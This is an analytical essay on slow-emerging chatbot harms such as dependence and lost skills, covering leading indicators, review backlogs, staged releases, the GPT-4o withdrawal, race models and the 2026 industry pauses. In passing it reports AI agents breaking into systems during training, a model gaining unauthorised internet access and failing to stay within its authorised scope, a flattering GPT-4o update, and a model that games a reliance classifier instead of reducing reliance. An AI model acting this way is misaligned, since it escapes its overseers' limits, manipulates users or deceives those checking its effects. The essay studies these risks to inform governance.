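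The drugs had improved the indicator and more than doubled the death rate. Irregular beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it, and the drugs could cause fatal heart rhythms of their own. In general, the change in the final outcome is

β × Δ*S* + γ,

where Δ*S* is the change in the indicator, β is the effect of the indicator on the outcome, and γ is everything the treatment does by other routes. Someone who watches only the indicator misses γ, and may also have the wrong β.

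A developer could make the same mistake with a chatbot. Suppose each ten-minute reduction in daily use lowers a person's risk of dependence by one percentage point. The developer adds a lifelike voice, and people spend ten minutes less a day with the chatbot because talking is faster than typing. But the voice also makes the chatbot feel more like a friend, which raises the risk by three points. Overall, the risk rises by two points even though daily use has fallen.

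An indicator can also stop working because developers train models to score well on it. If a classifier detects emotional reliance from certain phrases, a model trained to lower the classifier's score may learn to steer users away from those phrases without making them less reliant.

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which could be an early indicator of harm. To find out whether it predicts later harm, researchers would have to measure it in many people and then wait to see whether the harm appears. If the relationship held for later models, they would have to do this in full only once. CAST is a reason to keep checking that it holds, because irregular heartbeats had predicted deaths correctly until a treatment changed them.

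### Flags that nobody reads

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2026 the Observer described a months-long backlog of flagged conversations. If a classifier flags a conversation in a second but a person takes three months to reach it, the recognition delay is still three months.

A small shortage of reviewers can create a large backlog. Suppose a classifier flags 12,000 conversations a day and reviewers can read 10,000. After 300 days, 600,000 conversations are waiting, and a newly flagged one will wait 60 days if reviewers read them in order. A more sensitive classifier catches more of the real cases but makes the wait longer. If it flags 15,000 a day, the wait after 300 days is 150 days.

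Reviewers can put the most urgent conversations first, which makes sense when someone may be about to die. But the early signs of a slow harm tend to be mild, so reviewers get to them last. Developers can avoid this by having staff regularly review a small random sample of the mild flags, or by tracking how the number of mild flags changes over time. If a harm shows only in the pattern across many users, developers may learn more from this number than from any single conversation.

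### How much faster monitoring helps

The formula for the number of flawed releases shows how far better monitoring can reduce that number. The table assumes a release every seven weeks, two months to make a fix, and monitoring that cuts the recognition delay from 12 months to one.

| Latency | Flawed releases with a 12-month recognition delay | Flawed releases with a 1-month recognition delay |
|---|---|---|
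| None | 9 | 2 |
| 1 year | 17 | 10 |
| 3 years | 32 | 25 |

Better monitoring prevents seven flawed releases in each row. That is most of them when the harm appears immediately, but fewer than a quarter when it takes three years to appear, and in that case perfect monitoring would prevent only one more. To reduce the remaining number, a developer has to make fixes faster, act on a leading indicator before it can be sure, or release fewer models in the meantime.

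## Would slower or narrower releases help?

Releasing a system to fewer people at first can prevent most cases of a slow harm, but only if the group stays small for about as long as the harm takes to appear. Waiting longer between releases does less to reduce the number of people harmed. Both policies keep a product from people who would have benefited from it, and neither limits what developers do with unreleased models.

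### Interval, exposure and withdrawal

Someone who wants AI developers to slow down might want them to release models less often, offer each new model to fewer people at first, or make models easier to withdraw.

With a longer release interval, fewer new models come out before anyone recognises a harm. If recognising it takes three years, a developer that releases a flagship every 11 weeks will have released 14 more by then, while one that releases yearly will have released three. But if every model has the same flaw and the same number of users, the same number of people are harmed under either schedule. A longer interval reduces harm when later models are more dangerous than earlier ones, provided the developer does not make each step larger. It also makes a late harm easier to trace, because someone who uses a chatbot for two years will have used two or three versions instead of about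 ten.

Releasing to fewer users at first exposes fewer people during the detection lag. It does not shorten latency, and it can lengthen the recognition delay because a smaller group produces fewer cases to notice.

Making a release easier to withdraw helps only after somebody has recognised the harm. Withdrawal then stops new exposure, but it cannot help people whose past use will harm them later.

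### How many people should go first?

The following calculation is an original illustration with invented figures. Suppose that *N* people use a system, and that each year of use harms a fraction *h* of them. Each harm appears *L* years after the exposure that caused it, and experts recognise the problem once they have seen *k* cases. No cases appear for the first *L* years. After that *hN* appear each year, so recognition comes after

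*L* + *k* / (*hN*)

years. By then the system has caused

*hNL* + *k*

cases, including those that have not appeared yet. The table uses *h* = 1 in 100,000 and *k* = 50.

| Users | Recognition with a 3-year latency | Cases caused by then | Recognition with no latency | Cases caused by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 years | 80 | 5 years | 50 |
| 10 million | 3.5 years | 350 | 6 months | 50 |
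| 100 million | 3.05 years | 3,050 | 18 days | 50 |
| 1 billion | 3.005 years | 30,050 | 2 days | 50 |

With a three-year latency, releasing the system to 100 million users instead of 10 million means the harm is recognized about five months earlier, but there are 2,700 more cases. When the fiftieth case appears among 100 million users, another 3,000 people have already had the exposure that will harm them, so withdrawing the system that day would not save them. With no latency, the system causes 50 cases whatever the number of users, so starting with a small group only delays the discovery.

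The developer also has to keep the group small long enough. Suppose it starts with 10 million users, sees no cases in the first year and expands to 100 million. The fiftieth case still appears after three and a half years. By then the system has caused 2,600 cases, only 450 fewer than if the developer had started with 100 million users.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is the benefit to users. By the time the harm is recognized, a group of 100 million has had 305 million person-years of use, and a group of 10 million has had 35 million. The smaller release therefore prevents 2,700 cases but gives up 270 million person-years of use, or 100,000 for each case prevented. If a year's use is worth $100 to the average person, preventing one case costs $10 million. That might be worth paying to prevent a death, but not to prevent a few months of loneliness.

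Releasing a system to a small group first is valuable because the developer does not know the rate of harm in advance. If the rate were known, a small first group would make little sense, because each person-year would bring the same average benefit and risk, and a product safe enough for 10 million people would be safe enough for 100 million. Suppose the system harms one person in 1,000 each year. A release to 100 million people would cause about 300,000 cases before anyone recognised the problem, while a release to 100,000 people would cause 350 before anyone recognised it, after three and a half years.

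The calculation also assumes that experts recognise the harm at the fiftieth case and that the developer stops it at once. If recognising and stopping it took another year, there would be 1,000 more cases among 100 million users but only 100 more among 10 million, so a small group would help even with no latency.

Fifty cases would be enough for a rare and distinctive disease, but may be too few for psychosis, where researchers need a comparison with non-users. A restricted release provides that comparison if the developer chooses the first users at random. If the developer starts with business customers, it learns little about teenagers who talk to a chatbot at night. People outside the first group may also use an older model or a rival's model, so the restriction might not reduce their exposure to chatbots.

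Someone also has to measure the right thing in the first group. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, which reproduces New York Times reporting, says OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before its joint research with MIT in autumn 2024. By then GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for months.

### The case against delaying release

Delaying a release can mean losing its benefits, and if society can discover a harm only through real use, as in Gans's model, delay also postpones that discovery. This is a good objection to holding back a release altogether, but a weaker one to restricting it, because in the example a restricted release reveals a slow harm only a few months later than a full one.

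*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog essay from mid-2026, makes a different objection. Its main concern is that an AI system, or a few people controlling one, could seize power. The essay argues that the danger begins when a developer uses a model internally to automate its own research. That model shapes the goals of its successor, so it may be too late to intervene by the time the successor is ready for release.

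Delaying the release would not prevent this, and it would widen the gap between the company's internal models and those available to everyone else. The public would understand less about what AI can do, and outside safety researchers would have weaker models to study. A few companies would hold more of the power that AI brings. When the public got access, it would face a bigger jump in capability.

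The author tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The author thinks the model poses little risk of a global catastrophe and so would have preferred a release soon after training.

*Beware delaying public deployment* also gives arguments for delay. Delay probably reduces short-term misuse, such as cyberattacks. Public release lets other developers use a model for their own research or train new models on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field. The paper calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of releasing models publicly.

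Others had already warned that danger can begin before release. Korzekwa's *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) argues that advanced AI can endanger the public during development and testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves could steal an unreleased model and insiders could misuse one. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents happened during training and testing, which supports these warnings. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* concludes that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build.

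These are strong reasons not to rely on release dates to prevent every kind of harm. They are much weaker reasons against using a narrow release to prevent dependence or loss of skill, because the public cannot become dependent on a model that only a company's staff can use.

A narrow release can also inform the public. The essay dismisses limited releases on the grounds that access for selected partners, such as those in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, would provide few of the benefits of public access. But if a developer released a model to 10 million ordinary people, journalists, researchers and politicians could find out what it can do. A developer could also release a model widely for programming and research while restricting features more likely to cause slow harms, such as a lifelike voice or a memory of past conversations.

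### Does slow adoption already give society time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society has more time to adapt than the pace of new models suggests. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but organisations change slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

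One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators such as the FDA require evidence of safety.

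In the calculation above, slow adoption would keep *N* small without an imposed limit. This is plausible for hospitals and power stations, but not for chatbots at home. People can start confiding in a chatbot without the redesign a factory might need, and ChatGPT's weekly users have increased about twelvefold since 2023. An average across working hours is also a poor guide to use by the minority who talk to a chatbot for hours every evening.

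For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over drastic measures to control a future superintelligence. For slow harms, resilience might mean well-staffed crisis services, or schools that regularly test pupils without AI. Such measures are useful when evidence is late because they can limit damage before anyone has traced its cause. But a slow harm can weaken the people meant to respond to it, as Wentworth suggested in his discussion of leaded gasoline.

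### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when the model had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Paying users objected, and OpenAI restored their access within days. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first attempt.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o within five days, and the complaints came before the withdrawal. Attachment is a likely reason for the difference, since people had used the update for a few days and GPT-4o for more than a year. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the same model in April, while in August it introduced a new one that many users found colder.

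The August protests give some direct evidence of attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, for instance by calling it a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how some committed users felt but not how common the feeling was.

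Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged in October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. OpenAI kept offering it for months afterwards. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that officials later told internal meetings they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Exposure during those months was much narrower than before, since only paying users could choose GPT-4o, but these were probably the people most attached to it.

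OpenAI also tried a partial withdrawal. According to Wu, the company confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This removed GPT-4o from the conversations where it seemed most dangerous and left it available for other uses. Some users objected to this as well.

By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, while To Vima suggests it could be hundreds of thousands. OpenAI said it could retire the model because newer ones offered more warmth and control over their style. It gave about two weeks' notice.

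The protest was nevertheless larger than in August. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. OpenAI retired the model anyway, so users' attachment delayed the withdrawal but did not prevent it. The protest also grew as the model's share of users shrank, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how many people object.

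Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. To Vima quotes a man who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former therapist who feared that removing it could lead to suicides. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. Even a repair may therefore distress people if it makes a chatbot's personality seem different. But a developer that keeps a harmful model for fear of causing grief gives more people time to become attached to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern because it leads users to oppose a model's retirement.

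The way a developer withdraws a model may affect the reaction. In Lai's sample, 52% of the 31 posts that used strong language about the change being forced or imposed also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The result is tentative because the first group is so small. Lai suggests that developers offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Optional access would ease the loss but leave the most attached users exposed to the old model, so it is a poor choice when that model is the problem.

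Even the final retirement was incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the retired models remained available through the API, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were already building their own replacements with the API.

### Has a developer set its interval by the detection lag?

OpenAI's March 2025 account of iterative deployment does not tie the time between releases to how long harms take to appear. A year later, the company came closer to such a rule for a single feature.

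In October 2025, Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotic text. *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, another Wall Street Journal report (in Hindustan Times), says OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, partly because they feared users would become emotionally dependent. OpenAI's staff had identified similar risks, including compulsive use and the loss of offline relationships. The company still intended to release the feature and said it had a plan to monitor long-term effects.

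The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely and planned "long-term research" on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release it. Slow harms were only one reason for the delay. OpenAI also had trouble filtering out illegal content, its age checks were unreliable, and some investors thought the feature would bring in too little money to justify the risk to the company's reputation. Holding back a flagship model for the same research would have been much more expensive.

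Nobody knows how long an unrecognised harm will take to appear, but a developer could base its interval on how long earlier harms took. Kirk and colleagues found growing attachment within four weeks, and Strömberg and colleagues found lower exam scores within six months. A developer could therefore test a new companion feature on a limited group for at least a month, and a new homework tool for at least six months, before offering either to everyone. Longer tests could reveal more, since the loss in exam scores may take about two years to develop fully. The developer could continue releasing other models and features in the meantime.

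## Can one developer slow down while its rivals do not?

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their AI training in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. These pauses lasted from 11 days to about six weeks. Evidence of a slow harm could take a year or more to appear, and a developer that waits that long alone may lose its customers to companies that don't wait.

### A game between two developers

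The following game and its figures are invented for illustration. Two developers, A and B, have each finished a chatbot feature that may make users dependent on it. Each can release the feature now or spend a year testing and fixing it. If both make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one releases now, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Each developer therefore earns 30 more by releasing now than by waiting, whatever its rival does.

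Each early release also causes harm worth 100, and the developer bears part of this through damages and lost reputation. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a private laboratory's objective in this way, as its profit minus the share of discounted harm that it bears. Suppose that the share is 40% and that the developer discounts the future at 20% a year. If it has to pay after *t* years, the cost it considers when it decides is

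40 / 1.2^*t*.

If the developer has to pay at once, the cost of 40 exceeds the gain of 30, so both developers wait. If it pays after three years, the cost is only 23, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 57 |
| A releases | A 57, B 20 | A 27, B 27 |

A now earns more by releasing than by waiting, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release and earn 27 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had waited. With these figures, the deterrent fails if payment is more than about 19 months away. Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm would release early if payment were more than six and a half years away.

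Late harms are also harder to trace to a product. If half the victims could not prove what had harmed them, the cost after three years would fall again, from 23 to 12.

The game leaves out the benefit to users of getting the feature a year earlier. It also assumes that the developers choose only once, when they actually compete again with every release. Suppose A keeps waiting only as long as B does. If B stops waiting, it gains 7 in that round and loses 23 in every later one, because A stops waiting too. Two developers could therefore both wait without a contract if each could see what the other was doing. This becomes much harder if one of them thinks the next release will decide the contest.

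### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

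A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = μ / (*en*),

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. Cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning, but makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more rivals there are fewer such cases, so the team has less to lose by taking risks.

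If a team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a winner with a narrow lead takes few precautions. The table applies the formulas to teams with *e* = 1. A team can greatly improve its position by cutting precautions when μ is low, but capability decides most races when μ is high.

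| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception in the table occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability decides the race. A team then takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

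Knowing about capabilities also tends to increase the danger. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams and *e* = μ = 0.5, knowing both capabilities instead of just their own lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%.

AI developers know a good deal about each other's capabilities, because anyone can test a released AI system. In the model of competing teams, such information is harmful. This result is not an argument against outside inspectors who check a company's precautions, because it concerns information about capability, and the teams in the model have no way to make an agreement that inspectors could verify.

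The percentages are not forecasts, and the model fits slow harms poorly. In the model, a disaster leaves the winning team with nothing. A developer whose chatbot slowly makes people dependent can keep its profits for years, so it has a stronger reason to cut precautions. But AI developers regularly lose the lead and regain it, so finishing second hurts them less than it hurts a team in the model.

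### Signs of competitive pressure

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that it took two months to find some of the model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could reasonably explain the shorter time for tests a computer can run, but automation does not help with capabilities that people take two months to notice.

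In their lawsuit, Adam Raine's parents allege more specifically that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. In July 2024, before the lawsuit, The Washington Post published employees' accounts of a one-week test. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. No court has decided whether the company rushed the tests. Even a few more months of testing would probably not have revealed the effects of a year's use.

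Developers' safety policies also allow for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. Since April 2025, OpenAI has said it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

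This clause makes some sense for dangerous information. If people can already learn from a rival's model how to attack a power station, a second model that provides the same information adds less danger. The reasoning fails for emotional dependence, because each new companion chatbot can harm its own users no matter how many others are available.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the same result when capabilities are public, since the leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead.

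### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless slowed down later that year. Anthropic had already stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July while it looked for break-ins by its agents. The table lists the main decisions that followed.

| Decision | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
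| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Stronger security and alignment |

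OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the August details. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the cause of the September pause, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives how long it lasted. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports the Anthropic delay.

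These decisions delayed research and took up computing power and staff. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic announced its delay despite a new duty to shareholders. Its shares had begun trading on Nasdaq 11 days earlier, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

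All the pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued in August, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects in November. The pauses barely affected OpenAI's releases. During the 11-day pause, it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. It replaced its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days, the median interval for its flagships that year.

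Anthropic's lead may also have helped it to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop some work for a few weeks despite competition, but much weaker evidence that a company in third place could do the same or that any developer could wait a year.

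### Have slow harms caused a pause?

All four decisions in the table were responses to break-ins, hacking abilities or doubts about control over a model, not to dependence, delusions or loss of skill.

Developers sometimes pause without waiting for an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no safety incident had caused the November delay, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that he called it proactive. The delay was still meant to guard against the dangers such incidents involve, such as thieves stealing a model or the company losing control of it.

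OpenAI's postponement of adult mode comes closest to a pause over a slow harm, but it involved a single feature with doubtful profits. In the two-developer game, a loss of 23 would be enough to make both developers wait if being first were worth 10 instead of 30.

OpenAI's policy made it unlikely to pause over a slow harm. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company tracks a risk only if the harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual dependence that a person can recover from would not qualify. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but the changes it described concerned security, monitoring and alignment.

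Competition is only one possible reason why there have been no such pauses. Stopping a training run is a sensible response to a model that escapes from its test environment, but it does not help people who already depend on a released chatbot. Restricting a feature would help them more. The evidence on harms that develop slowly has also been much weaker than a transcript of a break-in. Four decisions by two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

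### Asking everyone to slow down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. At the time of one published count, 1,171 people had signed it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI research if it became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

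On 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

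Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. When a harm is slow to appear, extra time helps even without new research, because the harm can be observed only after enough time has passed.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

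On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Under it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities, have an internal team verify its controls, accept an external auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word text contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and that the leading laboratories were already doing most of what it asks. The companies had publicly asked for more than they signed. The accord does not limit how fast anyone may train or release models, so it does not change the incentives in the game.

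The companies tried again on 30 November. Amodei proposed that Congress require audits and give the government power to block training or releases. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that he also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Anthropic adopted an experimental wait of its own, which Business Standard gives as 14 days. Anthropic called this a first step, but it behaved much as the game predicts by adopting a shorter wait than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

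Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They also wanted common standards so that companies that spend more time on safety would not lose out to faster ones. Ya Libnan reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

None of these proposals would make a developer wait for evidence about users. Amodei's period of 60 to 90 days would restrict a model's use inside the company, but the company could release the model to the public during that time. Longer intervals between model generations might leave more time to notice slow harms, but only as a side effect.

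### Agreements between rivals

Rivals could agree to slow down without a new law, but in the United States their agreement might violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise to slow development together resembles a limit on output, and a good safety reason might not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. Companies that jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetables face much less legal risk.

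On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false. One of their exhibits is Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption.

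AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, calls the request "moat-digging" and fears that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials think existing law already allows companies to cooperate on safety. Official guidance from 2014 allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, but it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates.

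Whether a developer slows down alone or with its rivals matters less for harms that emerge slowly than for a slowdown in training. Developers could share the results of long user trials, early warning signs and methods for measuring dependence, while each decided for itself when to release. Sharing evidence would help all of them recognize harms sooner. They would still benefit from releasing first, however, so a developer might release a feature that a rival's trial had shown to be risky.

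### Liability and law

Stricter liability could make waiting profitable, but it has to be stricter the longer a harm takes to appear. In the two-developer game, a developer waits if it expects to pay at least 30% of a harm that appears at once. If payment comes after three years, the share has to be at least 52%. A government could avoid this problem by requiring insurance or a deposit at the time of release. A premium of 40 paid immediately would deter early release however long the harm took to appear. But an insurer would have to estimate the harm before anyone had evidence of it.

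A law that made both developers wait would give each of them 50 instead of 27, so companies can sincerely want a rule they would not follow alone. They may also want it because it hurts smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits while developers of small custom models cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar complaint. This is a serious objection to expensive duties on every developer. It is a weaker objection to requiring a trial for companion features only above, say, 10 million users, because a start-up could grow a long way before it had to comply.

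Slow harms may also be easier to regulate than training. A US law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model, so a company that fears falling behind has a strong argument against slowing down. But a country can apply the same rules to every company that offers chatbots to its residents. Foreign developers would then gain no advantage in that market, although people could still download open-weight models.

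Badly placed rules can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it into a product. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds more. They share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety.

In a simple version of the model, a safety rule can make the product less safe. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.75. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. The developer now adds nothing, because the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.9 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls to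 0.09, and the product's safety falls to 0.9.

If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and each company makes 0.84, more than without any rule. Laufer and colleagues find both effects in a wide range of cases. They model companies at different stages of production rather than rivals, and they assume that revenue depends on safety, which is doubtful when customers cannot see a slow harm. Their result is still relevant to companion apps built on another company's model. If a law required only the app's operator to prevent dependence, and set a low standard, the model's developer would have less reason to prevent it during training.
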